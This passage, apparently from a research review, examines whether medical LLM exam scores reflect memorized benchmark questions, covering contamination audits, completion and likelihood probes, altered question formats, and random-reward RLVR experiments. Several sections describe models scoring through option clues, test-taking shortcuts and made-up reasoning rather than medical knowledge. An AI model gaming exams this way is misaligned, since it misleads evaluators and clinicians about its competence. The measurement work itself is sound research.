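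Comparing the two question sets doesn't support a simple memorization explanation either. MedQA overlapped far more with Dolma, yet scores fell more on MedMCQA. OLMo showed no drop on MedQA and a three-point drop on MedMCQA, which is about ten questions. Gallifant and colleagues think the heavy overlap explains why MedQA scores held up. This would require a model to recognize a long case even after a drug in it is renamed. That is possible, but then a small drop could mean either that the model understands the medicine or that it has memorized the case very well. OLMo's score may also have held up because, at 31%, it had little room to fall.

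### Overlap counts by developers

Developers can search their own training data, including data they never release. Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues (2026) did this in *MedPsy* for two small medical models built on Qwen3. They had fine-tuned the models on about ten million generated examples, then on questions from the MedQA and MedMCQA training splits, and then trained them with reinforcement learning on AlphaMed's question set. They compared the text of their training corpus with seven tests, removed every test question that matched, and scored the same models again on the remaining questions.

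| Test | Questions | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, health subjects | 1,089 | 125 (11.48%) |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 17 (0.69%) |
| AfriMedQA | 3,910 | 10 (0.26%) |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 3 (0.24%) |
| MMLU-Pro, health | 818 | 1 (0.12%) |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 1 (0.02%) |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 0 |

The removal hardly changed anything. The 4B model's average went from 70.54% to 70.36%, and the ranking of the models stayed the same.

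The MMLU row is notable because Vitabile and colleagues did not knowingly use any MMLU questions. They did use generated questions from a public collection, but some of its sections share names with MMLU subjects, such as "college medicine" and "professional medicine", so the generated questions may not all be new.

The scores before and after removal imply that the 4B model answered about 98% of those 125 questions correctly and 89% of the rest, assuming that the MMLU score pools all the questions. By the same calculation, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, the model it was built on, also got about 98% of the matched questions without having been trained on the MedPsy corpus, so the 4B model's high score on them need not come from memorizing that corpus. MedGemma-1.5-4B, from a different developer, got about 90% of the matched questions and 65% of the others. The matched questions may be easy, or they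 may be so widely copied that they were already in all three models' training data. In either case, the extra copies in the MedPsy corpus made no visible difference to its 4B model.

The search also found some MedQA training questions in the MedXpertQA test and some MedMCQA training questions in AfriMedQA, a set of exam questions from African countries. The overlap with MedXpertQA matters for AlphaMed, which trained on MedQA and MedMCQA questions and then gained 9 and 11 points on MedXpertQA. Only 17 MedXpertQA questions matched anything in the MedPsy corpus, which contains 9,176 MedQA training questions and 129,231 from MedMCQA. Exact copies in the training questions could therefore account for less than one point of AlphaMed's gain.

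String matching misses paraphrases, so the true overlap is probably higher than three of 1,273 questions. A more serious limit is that the count covers only the data Vitabile and colleagues added, which was the last and smallest part of the model's training data. Alibaba had already pretrained Qwen3 on text that nobody outside the company can search.

### Completion probes

When the pretraining corpus is closed, a researcher can still test the model itself. In partial-prompt completion, the researcher gives the model the first part of a test question, asks it to continue, and measures how close the continuation is to the original. One version, which Nananukul and Kejriwal call guided prompting, also gives the model the name of the dataset. Common measures of closeness are edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, and ROUGE, which counts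 shared words or phrases. Nananukul and Kejriwal's own probe, the reconstruction test, hides the whole question.

A long, exact match is strong evidence of contamination. Many writers could follow "burning when she urinates" with "she has no fever", but a model that also supplies the same laboratory values in the same order has almost certainly trained on the question. A failure to match is much weaker evidence that the question was absent from the training data.

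He, Huang and colleagues (2025) used such a probe in *MedFact* to argue that models had not seen the paper's benchmark of 2,116 Chinese medical texts for fact-checking. They gave nine models the first half of each text and compared each continuation with the second half. The ROUGE scores, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 means all the words match, ranged from about 0.08 to 0.155. Qwen3-235B-A22B, the only Qwen model among the nine, scored 0.129.

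The models probably had not seen the benchmark, mainly because its source texts came from a company's unpublished archive. The probe adds little evidence. He et al. did not run it on a text that the models were known to have memorized, so we can't tell how high a model would score on a text it remembered. They had also used language models to paraphrase the texts, so a model that had memorized an original would have continued in the original's wording, which would have lowered its score.

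Completion probes measure what a model writes under a given prompt, which depends on many things besides memory. For example, Doubao-Seed-1.6 scored 0.133 in its standard mode and 0.082 in its thinking mode. If the two modes share the same weights, the model had stored the same text in both cases, yet its score was more than a third lower in thinking mode.

So a negative result doesn't rule out that the model saw the question in pretraining. After chat training, it may answer questions instead of continuing them. It may have seen a different version of the question, such as the original web page, before the MedQA team deleted an option. Most importantly for exam scores, it may have stored the answer without the wording. A model that learned from one question-bank page to link "22 weeks pregnant" and "burning" with nitrofurantoin can pick E every time without being able to recite any of the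 case.

### What the probes find when exposure is certain

Testing a probe on models known to have trained on the questions can show how much it misses. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) did this in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications*, using models fine-tuned on the training splits of MedQA and MedMCQA. They gave each model 50 tokens of a training example and checked whether it reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens of the original. They also removed an answer option from a question and asked the model to supply it.

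The table compares fine-tuned models with the baselines that Li and colleagues chose for them. The percentages for options count exact matches only.

| Fine-tuned model and its baseline | Question set | 30-token match, baseline → fine-tuned | Removed option supplied, baseline → fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Med-Llama-3-8B (Llama-3-Instruct-8B) | MedQA | 3.10% → 4.20% | 6.45% → 15.02% |
| Med-Llama-3-8B (Llama-3-Instruct-8B) | MedMCQA | 0.07% → 0.19% | 14.22% → 18.10% |
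| gpt-oss-20B, fine-tuned (gpt-oss-20B) | MedQA | 1.70% → 3.05% | 14.15% → 18.76% |
| gpt-oss-20B, fine-tuned (gpt-oss-20B) | MedMCQA | 0.07% → 0.11% | 11.27% → 16.50% |
| Meditron-7B (Llama-2-Chat-7B) | MedQA | 3.80% → 3.80% | 5.30% → 7.30% |
| Meditron-7B (Llama-2-Chat-7B) | MedMCQA | 0.03% → 0.12% | 12.44% → 13.70% |

The 30-token measure barely changes, so an auditor who relied on it would have found almost no evidence of contamination in Med-Llama-3-8B's continuations of MedMCQA questions, even though the model had trained on all of them. Asking the model to fill in a removed answer option is a more sensitive test, presumably because the model needs to recall only a few words.

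Li and colleagues summarize the option results as 14% to 21%. That range leaves out some of their own fine-tuned models, including Meditron-7B on MedQA at 7.3%. It also doesn't measure how much fine-tuning added, since several baselines were already above 11%. These baselines may have seen the questions earlier, or they may be good at guessing. The fourth option of a multiple-choice question is sometimes obvious from the other three, especially when it is "none of the above". LLaMA-Chat-7B, whose public fine-tuning data contain neither set, supplied only 2.8% of the options on MedQA and 6.0% on MedMCQA. But it is an old, weak model that would guess badly, so a stronger model might supply more of the options without having seen them.

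The 14% to 21% figures come from models that trained on the questions at the very end, in a question-and-answer format. Researchers then tested them on those same questions. The figures don't estimate how much of MedQA a model memorizes in pretraining, where a page from a question bank is a tiny part of trillions of tokens and a great deal of other training follows it.

Even among fine-tuned models, memorization depends heavily on how the training was done. The released version of PMC-LLaMA-13B reproduced 30-token runs from 18.2% of the MedQA examples. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same kind of model on the same data, it reproduced such runs from 3.0% of them. They suspect that the original developers trained for too long. Knowing that a question was in the training data is therefore weak evidence that the model remembers it.

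Most of the text that Meditron-7B had memorized survived supervised fine-tuning on exam questions. Li and colleagues compared the passages that the model reproduced before and after this fine-tuning. Of the clinical-guideline passages that either version reproduced, both reproduced between 62% and 87%, depending on the length of the prompt. For research abstracts, the overlap was between 50% and 76%. It seems likely that memorized text, including answers, would also survive RLVR, but Li and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

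### Tests based on likelihood

The remaining methods use the probabilities that a model assigns to a text. They need open weights or an interface that reveals these probabilities, but the model doesn't have to generate any text. A model tends to assign higher probabilities to text it trained on than to new text. It also assigns high probabilities to simple text, whether or not it trained on it, so the main difficulty is telling whether a high probability comes from training or from simplicity.

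Min-K%++ tries to correct for this token by token. For each token x_t, it takes the log-probability that the model gave it and compares this with the mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t of the log-probabilities over all the tokens that could have come next:

$$z_t = \frac{\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

The score is the average of the lowest K% of these values, often the lowest 20%. Text from the training data should contain few tokens to which the model assigns very low probability. The score needs no second model or reference text, but someone still has to decide how high a score must be to count as suspicious.

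Another test uses the order of the questions. A published dataset has a fixed order, and a model trained on the file may assign the questions a higher probability in that order than in any other. If the model did not train on the file, the published order should be no more likely than a shuffled one. The auditor shuffles the questions many times and counts how often a shuffled version is at least as likely as the published one. With 10,000 shuffles, the p-value is one plus that count, divided by 10,001. A very small p-value suggests that the model trained on the file. The test cannot detect training on the original web pages, where the questions appear in a different order, and those pages may be the more important source of contamination for MedQA.

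### An audit of medical image questions

In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) tried both of these on models that read images. They audited four open models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, on three sets of questions about medical images: SLAKE-En, PathVQA and VQA-RAD. They added a fifth model, MedGemma-4B-IT, for a sample of 4,999 questions from OmniMedVQA. Their control was BLIP-2, an older general model that they considered very unlikely to have trained on medical questions.

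The control was the most valuable part of the design. At first, the order test gave p-values below 0.01 for two of the twelve combinations of model and question set, including LLaVA-OneVision on PathVQA. BLIP-2 gave a similar result on PathVQA. The effect disappeared for both models when Xu and colleagues put the questions in an arbitrary order. PathVQA groups its questions by slide, which makes neighbouring questions easier for any model to predict.

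The other result, Qwen2.5-VL on SLAKE-En, held up under the checks, and BLIP-2 showed nothing on the same questions. With more shuffles, the p-value was 0.0005, or 0.0135 after correction for the 27 tests in the audit, which is good but not overwhelming evidence. On OmniMedVQA, the order test flagged all five models but not BLIP-2, and Xu and colleagues advise treating the public copy as contaminated. The InfiMed2 team reported gains from RLVR on this set, among others, but the audit did not include InfiMed2's base model.

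Min-K%++ did worse. Xu and colleagues compared each model's Min-K%++ score on a question with the median of the other models' scores, and treated unusually high differences as a sign of exposure. Several models looked contaminated, but BLIP-2 looked just as contaminated when they added it. If one model in a small group has low scores on everything, it pulls the median down and makes all the others appear contaminated. This is evidence against comparing models in small groups, but it doesn't show that Min-K%++ fails when an auditor has a proper reference.

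They also compared the SLAKE-En images with 1.85 million figures from medical articles. Under one image-comparison model, 19.8% of the images had a very close match, and under a stricter one, 4.2% did. The team examined 20 flagged images by eye and found that, with at most one doubtful exception, the matches showed the same kind of scan from the same angle but of different patients. Without this manual check, they might have reported the 19.8% as leaked.

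### How often the detectors are right

Contamination detectors usually do well in the papers that introduce them, where researchers have millions of documents and know exactly what the model trained on. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three detectors under conditions closer to a real audit, on 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The detectors were right in 201 of 335 cases (60%).

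LLM Dataset Inference combines several weak signs of exposure, including Min-K%-type scores, and tests whether they are stronger for a suspect set than for a set that was certainly not in the model's training data. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference replaces this second set with synthetic text from another model. CoDeC precedes each question with another example from the same dataset and measures whether the model then assigns the question a higher or lower probability. The extra example should raise the probability if the dataset is unfamiliar, so if it often lowers it, the model was probably trained on the data.

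The table leaves out the results for Polish-language models. The last row, added here for comparison, shows how many answers a detector would get right if it always reported no exposure.

| Detector | Pythia models, 2,000 documents per set | OLMo 2, general benchmarks | Seven medical models, MedQA and MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 28 of 32 | 12 of 18 | 18 of 28 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 12 of 32 | 13 of 15 | Not run |
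| CoDeC | 16 of 32 | 9 of 18 | 11 of 28 |
| Always "no exposure" | 16 of 32 | 15 of 18 | 14 of 28 |

LLM Dataset Inference works well on Pythia, a family of research models with fully public training data. On OLMo 2, it does worse than a detector that never reports that a model trained on a dataset. It reported that all three OLMo 2 models had trained on the training splits of MMLU and DROP, a reading test, when they had not. Zarzecki and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift. The method assumes that the suspect set and the unseen set differ only in whether the model has seen them. If one set is easier or comes from a different source, the method can wrongly report that the model trained on the suspect set.

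The size of the test sets is a separate problem. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference must train a text generator on the benchmark itself, and 2,000 documents are too few for it to produce convincing synthetic text. When Zarzecki and colleagues used synthetic text from a generator trained on nearly the full data, the number of correct answers on Pythia rose from 12 to 23 of 32. No medical exam set commonly used for testing is close to the size of that training data. LLM Dataset Inference needs less text, but the team still used at least 1,000 texts for the final test and 250 more to prepare it. MedQA's test set, with 1,273 questions, is barely large enough for that set-up, and MedBullets, with 308, is too small.

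LLM Dataset Inference failed to detect training on the MedQA training split in any of the seven models. MedQA's splits are random, so this was a fair comparison. On MedMCQA, the method detected training in four of the seven models. But MedMCQA's training questions come from mock tests and its held-out questions from real exams, and this kind of difference caused the false alarms on OLMo 2. Even if the four detections are correct, they may reflect this difference rather than training.

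The other 14 correct answers are all for held-out questions, where the method reported no exposure. Counting these as correct requires assuming that the questions were not in the models' pretraining data, which is what an auditor would be trying to find out.

Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical tests cannot yet replace a developer's record of the training data. For medical exam questions, their results support the stronger conclusion that a report of "no contamination detected" from one of these methods is very weak evidence that the questions were absent from the training data.

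### Which audits cover Qwen

Med-RLVR, Fleming-R1 and InfiMed2 all start from Qwen models, so for medical RLVR the practical question is what Qwen saw in pretraining.

| Audit | Qwen models | Material tested | Does it test whether Qwen's pretraining included MedQA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallifant and colleagues | Qwen2, in the drug-name test only | MedQA and MedMCQA with drug names swapped | No, the corpus search covered Dolma |
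| Vitabile and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, as starting points | Data added after pretraining | No |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-235B-A22B | Unpublished Chinese medical texts | No |
| Li and colleagues | None | MedQA and MedMCQA training questions | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | Questions about medical images | No |
| Zarzecki and colleagues | Qwen3 at 1.7B, 4B and 14B | GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU and DROP | No |

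None of these audits tests whether a Qwen2.5 or Qwen3 text model was trained on the MedQA questions before reinforcement learning began. The closest is Zarzecki and colleagues' test of Qwen3 on MMLU, the source of MMLU-Pro's health questions. In that test, they found signs of exposure in most of the model families they tried, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the training data actually contained the questions, and one of the two methods had wrongly indicated that OLMo 2 was trained on MMLU.

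Gallifant and colleagues offer Dolma as a rough guide to what is on the internet and acknowledge that the models they tested, apart from OLMo, were trained on other collections. Judging by Dolma, any developer who collected web text at that scale probably picked up at least some MedQA questions. But Dolma can't show how many reached Qwen, how many came with their answers, or how many Qwen retained.

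Alibaba could answer the first two of these questions by searching its own data. Outsiders have only the weights, but they can still run the order test on MedQA's published files for each Qwen model that medical teams use, with an older model as a control. A positive result would be useful evidence that the model was trained on those files, but a negative result wouldn't rule out training on the original question-bank pages, which the test can't detect.

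## Checking whether the score depends on remembered questions

Exposure to an exam question inflates a model's score only if the model would have done worse without it. Researchers can test this without seeing the training data. They change the question's wording but not its medical content, as in the drug-name swaps, and compare the model's scores on the two versions.

If the score drops, there are three likely reasons. The model may have answered the original question from memory and failed to recognize the new version. It may have relied on clues in the answer options that the change removed. Or the new version may be harder, for doctors too.

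### Taking away the answer options

In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal tested fourteen models from six providers in three settings, using 3,076 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and MedBullets. In the first setting, the models answered the questions in their usual form. In the second, they answered without seeing the options, and another model (Claude Sonnet 5) compared their answers with the official ones. In the third, the reconstruction test, they saw only the options and had to write the question. PubMedQA's options are always yes, no and maybe, so the researchers excluded it from the second and third settings. The main results for those two settings cover 2,576 questions and twelve of the models.

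Average accuracy on the 2,576 questions was 82.3% with the answer options and 50.9% without them. Every model's accuracy fell, by between 24 and 40 points.

Guessing explains some of this difference. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. Its score is k + (1 − k)/4, which equals 82.3% when *k* is 76.4%. Removing the chance to guess would therefore lower the score by about 6 points, leaving about 25 points unexplained.

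Some questions also make little sense without their options. For example, the official answer to "Which of the following is a tool used in gene editing?" is CRISPR. A model that answered zinc-finger nucleases, another such tool, would be right, but its answer would not match the key. A veterinarian who reviewed 50 of the grader's verdicts agreed with 49, so the grader seems to compare answers with the key reliably. The review didn't measure how many of the rejected answers were medically acceptable.

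The models may also have reasoned less without the options. According to Nananukul and Kejriwal's cost records, MedGemma 27B used about 180 tokens per question without the options and about 1,600 with them, including the prompt. The questions average 82 words, so 180 tokens leaves room for little more than a brief answer. A longer prompt may explain part of the difference, but the sample multiple-choice responses contain step-by-step reasoning. The two MedGemma models, which Google adapted for medicine, had the largest drops. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical models rely more on the options, but a lack of written reasoning could have the same effect.

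Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, removed the options more carefully. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite the last sentence of each question so that the question made sense without the options, and dropped questions that couldn't be rewritten this way. One model then matched each free-text answer to one of the original options. If none fitted, a second model decided whether the answer was correct anyway. Both teams tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, so their results for it can be compared.

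| How the options were removed | MedQA, with options | MedQA, without | MedMCQA, with options | MedMCQA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question unchanged, answer must match the key | 90.6% | 68.2% | 75.5% | 42.4% |
| Question reworded, other valid answers accepted | 91.8% | 89.6% | 76.6% | 69.8% |

With the answer options, the two teams got almost the same scores. Without them, scores on MedQA fell by 22.4 points in one study and 2.2 in the other. Removing questions can't explain the difference, because Cocchieri and colleagues removed only 14 of MedQA's 1,273. Their grading was more lenient, though, because it matched answers to the nearest of four options, which can turn a vague answer into a correct one. The effect of removing the options is probably between the two figures.

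Even a large drop would be weak evidence of memorization, because a model that has memorized "nitrofurantoin" as the answer to the pregnancy question can write it without seeing the options. Memorization could still contribute to the drop, since a model may recognize some answers that it can't produce unaided. But a drop in this test mainly supports the other two explanations, that the model uses the options to find the answer and that the task is harder without them.

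### Reconstructing the question

If a model can reconstruct a patient case from a few of its answer options, it has probably seen the question before. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's reconstruction test, success rates ranged from 9.3% of questions for Llama 3.1 8B to 26.8% for Qwen 3.7 Plus. Models that reconstructed more questions also scored higher on the exams, with a correlation of 0.87.

However, a reconstruction can pass this test while leaving out much of the original case. The prompt asked for a minimal question with no invented patient details, and the grader accepted any question that tested the same knowledge. Given ampicillin, ceftriaxone, ciprofloxacin, doxycycline and nitrofurantoin, a model that had never seen the pregnancy question might still guess that it asks how to treat a urinary infection in pregnancy. On average, accepted reconstructions recovered 18.5% of the original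 wording, with rare words counting for more, and rejected ones recovered 10.9%.

Nananukul and Kejriwal used two independent runs of Claude Opus 5.5 to inspect 120 accepted reconstructions. Both runs classified 107 as inferable from the options and textbook knowledge, and 10 as not testing the same thing as the original. Neither run found a distinctive detail that could only have come from memory, although the prompt had discouraged such details. In a separate completion probe, the models received the first half of each of 180 longer questions, and only 14 of their 4,320 continuations came close to the original text.

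The study also includes a negative control with newly written questions, but it tests the grader, not the models. The grader accepted 119 of 120 paraphrases as matching their originals and rejected all 156 pairs that combined a reconstruction with randomly chosen answers. A more useful control would be to show the models the options from questions written after their training and count how many of those questions they reconstruct. If they reconstructed 20% of the new questions, a rate of 27% on the old ones would be weak evidence that they had memorized them.

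### What familiarity could be worth in points

The models did better on the questions they could reconstruct. When given the answer options, they got 88.4% of these right and 81.0% of the others, a gap of 7.4 points. Without the options, the gap was 14.5 points. Still, most of their correct answers came from questions they could not reconstruct. Questions that a model reconstructed and answered correctly made up from 6.9% to 25.2% of the total, depending on the model.

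These figures allow a rough estimate of the effect on the total score. If a model can reconstruct 26.8% of the questions and scores 7.4 points higher on them than on the rest, its total score is about 2 points (0.268 × 7.4) higher than it would be without that advantage. With each model's own rate and gap, the estimate ranges from 0.9 to 1.8 points.

The true contribution of memory could be smaller, because easy questions are also easier to reconstruct. When Nananukul and Kejriwal compared different models on the same question, the models that reconstructed it were not measurably more likely to answer it correctly (an odds ratio of 1.07, where 1 means no association). The 7.4-point gap therefore comes from differences between questions. Difficulty is the obvious explanation, but some questions may also be so widely copied that every model has seen them.

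The effect of memory could also be larger, because a model that fails to reconstruct a question may still have stored its answer. Suppose a model has stored the answers to 30% of a test, gets all of those right and gets 70% of the others right. If memory raised its accuracy on the stored questions from 70% to 100%, it added 0.30 × 30 = 9 points to the score. But if the questions the model can reconstruct are just as likely as the others to have a stored answer, it will be equally accurate on both groups, so the gap and the estimate will both be zero. The 2 points are therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the effect of memory.

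For each provider, Nananukul and Kejriwal picked out the questions that only the larger of its two models answered correctly. The larger model's reconstruction rate for these questions was, on average, 6.5 points lower than its rate for questions in general. So the larger models' lead does not seem to come from familiar questions. However, the comparison covers only six pairs of models, and none of the pairs shows the effect of reinforcement learning.

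### Replacing the correct answer

*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A doctor who sees that the right treatment is missing should choose the new option. A clinician reviewed the modified questions and confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. This check was necessary because many exam questions ask for the best of several options. In the pregnancy question, removing nitrofurantoin would leave ampicillin and ceftriaxone, and a doctor might prefer one of them to "none".

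All six models scored lower on the modified questions. DeepSeek-R1 dropped the least, from 92.6% to 83.8%, and Llama-3.3-70B dropped the most, from 80.9% to 42.6%. These figures are imprecise because the test had only 68 questions, but Cocchieri and colleagues ran nearly the same test on 1,259 MedQA questions and got a very similar result for Llama-3.3-70B, a drop from 83.1% to 41.7%.

Bedi and colleagues take such drops as a sign that models are matching patterns instead of reasoning. Recall would produce these drops, because a model that has memorized the text of the right answer no longer finds it among the options. A habit of choosing the option most strongly associated with the symptoms would also produce them.

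But the task has also become harder. A model can pick the best of four options by ranking them, but to pick "none" it must determine that the other three are wrong. *CLEAR* (2026) measures how having more options to rule out affects accuracy. It starts with medical questions that have one correct and one wrong option, then adds more wrong ones. Each addition lowered accuracy, even for the strongest models. Because the correct answer stayed the same, the drops can't be explained by models recalling a different answer each time.

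Some models also hardly ever choose "none". In Cocchieri and colleagues' version of the test, MedGemma-4B's score fell from 64.6% to 5.9%. Choosing at random would have scored 25%, so the model was avoiding the correct option. A model that never chooses "none" scores zero on this test, even if it could answer all the original questions. A fairer version would add questions in which "none" replaces one of the wrong options. The researchers could then measure how often each model chooses "none" when that is the wrong answer, and allow for it.

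### Moving and relabelling the options

Cocchieri and colleagues tested eleven models on seven versions of each question. The table shows average accuracy over MedQA, MedMCQA and six medical subjects from MMLU for five of the models.

| Version | GPT-5-mini | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-3-4B | MedGemma-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.6% | 87.1% | 82.4% | 55.6% | 64.6% |
| Correct option always in position D | 90.1% | 86.4% | 83.9% | 52.8% | 60.1% |
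| Options without labels | 89.3% | 83.6% | 81.1% | 53.5% | 60.1% |
| Roman numerals in place of letters | 80.8% | 81.8% | 83.0% | 56.0% | 63.5% |
| Choose the three wrong options | 90.1% | 86.0% | 73.8% | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| "None" in place of the correct option | 64.1% | 63.5% | 42.0% | 15.0% | 5.9% |
| No options, last sentence reworded | 85.8% | 83.3% | 79.9% | 67.5% | 69.9% |

Putting the correct option in position D is the best test here of whether a model memorized answer letters. A model that had stored only "the answer is B" would now choose a wrong option. The large models' scores barely changed, so stored letters can't explain much of them. Some small models lost up to 5 points, which could come from stored letters or from a general preference for the earlier positions.

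Identifying the three wrong options requires the same medical knowledge as identifying the right one. GPT-5-mini did almost equally well on both tasks, but MedGemma-4B scored 24 points lower when asked for the wrong options. Since the small models lost far more than the large ones, the drop is most likely because the instruction to pick wrong options is harder to follow.

The results with Roman numerals suggest that a drop in score is not always a sign of memorization. When the option letters were changed to Roman numerals, all three OpenAI models in the study lost between 5 and 10 points, and none of the other eight lost more than about 1. Changing "B" to "II" should not affect a model's memory of a case or the clues in the options. It seems more likely that these models didn't always write the numerals in the required form or that the grader misread them.

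Cocchieri and colleagues also counted the questions that a model answered correctly in all seven versions. GPT-5-mini did so for 58.0% of the questions, although it scored 90.6% on the originals. Much of the difference comes from the "none" version, without which the figure rises to 72.4%.

None of these changes alters the patient's case. Cocchieri and colleagues reworded only the final sentence and left paraphrasing for later work. A model that recognizes a MedQA question by its opening lines could therefore do well on most of the seven versions, so stable scores don't prove that it isn't recalling the answers.

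### Hiding the question

The opposite test is to show the options and hide the question. With no question to reason about, a model that used neither clues nor memory would get about 25% with four options. Cocchieri and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini got 44.1% on MedQA this way, GPT-OSS-120B got 39.0% and Gemini-2.5-Flash got 38.8%. All three got close to 50% on the MMLU subjects.

*PersianMedQA* (2025) reports the same test on Iranian exam questions, where Gemini-2.5-Flash-Preview scored 35.6%. Its best subject was medical ethics, at 46.8%, where some of the clues are easy to see. The correct option often contains a phrase such as "informed consent", and an option in which the doctor withholds information from the patient is almost certainly wrong.

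Clues like these are the simplest explanation for scores above chance, but a model that has trained on a question may also recognize its options as a set and remember which one was correct. Testing the model on newly written questions would help distinguish these explanations, because only the clues would still be available.

Option-only scores also can't be subtracted from ordinary ones, because they show only what shortcuts are available. If a model scores 44% without the question and 94% with it, we can't attribute 44 of those 94 points to clues in the options, since the model may well work out the same answers from the case when it can read it.

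### Questions about an organ that doesn't exist

Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, tested models on multiple-choice questions about an invented organ. No textbook or question bank could have contained the answers, so neither recall nor medical knowledge could explain a high score. The models averaged 64%, while physicians scored 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

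In this design, a high score is evidence of shortcuts, whereas the other tests look for a drop in score. Griot and colleagues traced many of the correct answers to shallow cues, test-taking strategies and made-up reasoning. The 64% score doesn't carry over to real exams, because questions about a fictional organ may contain more clues than those from a licensing board. But it shows that models can find clues that trained doctors miss in medical-looking questions.

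Griot and colleagues also found that medically fine-tuned models beat their base models on these questions in English, though not in French. Since none of the models could have learned anything true about the organ, the medical training seems to have made them better at taking English-language medical exams. A higher MedQA score could partly reflect the same kind of gain. The study covered fine-tuned models, so it doesn't show whether RLVR has this effect.

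### Questions with a wrong official answer

Questions with wrong answer keys could also be used to test for recall, without changing the questions. If the key to the pregnancy question wrongly said doxycycline, a model that reasoned from the medicine would choose nitrofurantoin and lose the point, while a model that chose doxycycline might have memorized the answer from a question bank. This test is an inference, not an established method in medicine, but Nananukul and Kejriwal's audit of answer keys offers some material for it.

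On 107 of the 3,076 questions, all twelve models missed the official answer, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same option. Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Opus 5.5 examine the 107 official answers, with a second review of each one it questioned. It judged 18 to be wrong and another 47 to be outdated, ambiguous or no better than an alternative. Since no model gave the official answer to those 18 questions, either the models had not memorized it or their reasoning overrode it.

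That is evidence against recall on 18 questions, but it doesn't extend to the rest of the tests. The audit included the 107 questions because no model had matched the key. If all the models had memorized a wrong answer from the key, that question would be among the 1,448 they all got "right". The audit checked only 60 of those and found no problems. With a sample of that size, up to about 5% of the 1,448, or some 70 questions, could still have faulty keys.

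A proper test would require clinicians to look for errors in the answer key without seeing any model's answers. They would also need to know how often a model picks the wrong official answer for reasons other than recall. The exam's author may have followed an old guideline that is still in many textbooks, or made a mistake that is common on the web, and a model could learn the same error without ever seeing the question. If the model stops giving the official answer after someone rewrites the case, recall is the better explanation.

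The test would be most informative on one model before and after RLVR. The model should agree with wrong keys less often afterwards if training makes it better at medicine, and more often if training brings out stored answers. There may be too few wrong keys to measure this well. The audit found only 22 plainly wrong keys among 612 questions, most of which were chosen because models had missed them or disagreed.

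### From finished models to training gains

Nearly all of these studies test finished models, so they can't show whether RLVR changed how much a model depends on the answer options or on familiar questions. To find out, researchers have to test the model on the altered questions before and after RLVR, as they would with a fresh test.

Cocchieri and colleagues tested Gemma-3-4B alongside MedGemma-4B, its medical counterpart, which allows a rough comparison of this kind. MedGemma led by 9.0 points on the original questions but by only 2.4 when the answer options were removed. Gemma scored 12 points higher without the options, so it probably struggled with the multiple-choice format, and much of MedGemma's lead may come from handling that format better. The comparison covers everything Google did to adapt the model, not reinforcement learning alone. Two other pairs of general and medical models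 showed almost no difference in either setting.

The smaller version of AlphaMed started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Nananukul and Kejriwal's reconstruction study tested Llama 3.1 8B, presumably in the same instruction-tuned form. The model reconstructed 9.3% of the MedQA questions, and across the three question sets it correctly answered 74.5% of the questions it could reconstruct. If those were exactly the questions whose answers it had stored, recall could add at most 0.093 × (1 − 0.745), or about 2.4 points, to its MedQA score. AlphaMed gained 17.5 points on MedQA, so recall could explain the whole gain only if the reconstruction test missed most of the stored answers.

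On the ordinary exam, the same model got 67.5% of the MedQA test questions right with Nananukul and Kejriwal's prompt, whereas Liu, Wang and colleagues gave AlphaMed's starting score as 58.7%. If AlphaMed still scored 76.2% with that prompt, its gain would shrink from 17.5 points to 8.7. Nobody has tested AlphaMed with that prompt, so its score might rise too. But the change in prompt could plausibly account for half of the gain, far more than the reconstruction figures suggest for recall.

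## Random and incorrect rewards in mathematics, and why they can raise scores

To test whether a model's training needed a correct answer key, researchers change the reward and train the model again. Altering the exam questions can't test this, though it can show how the model reaches its answers. The best-known retraining experiments are in mathematics, as are all the results below except one test on database queries. The gains could be quite different on medical exams.

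### Five rewards for one model

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics-specialized version of Qwen2.5, using GRPO with 16 rollouts per question. They tested it on MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 problems, of which it got 49.4% right before training. They ran the training several times, each time with a different rule for earning a reward of 1.

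| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | The answer in the key | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | The base model's most common answer in 64 attempts, right or wrong | 27.1 points |
| Incorrect label | A wrong answer that was the base model's most common one | 24.1 points |
| Random | Winning a coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Format-only | Any answer inside a box | 13.8 points |

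Rewarding answers by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. With 500 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the order of the middle rows means little. But even the smallest gain is too large to be explained by which questions were on the test.

To get labels that were wrong but plausible, the team trained the incorrect-label run only on questions that the base model's most common answer got wrong. This run therefore differed from the others in its questions, which were probably harder, as well as in its reward.

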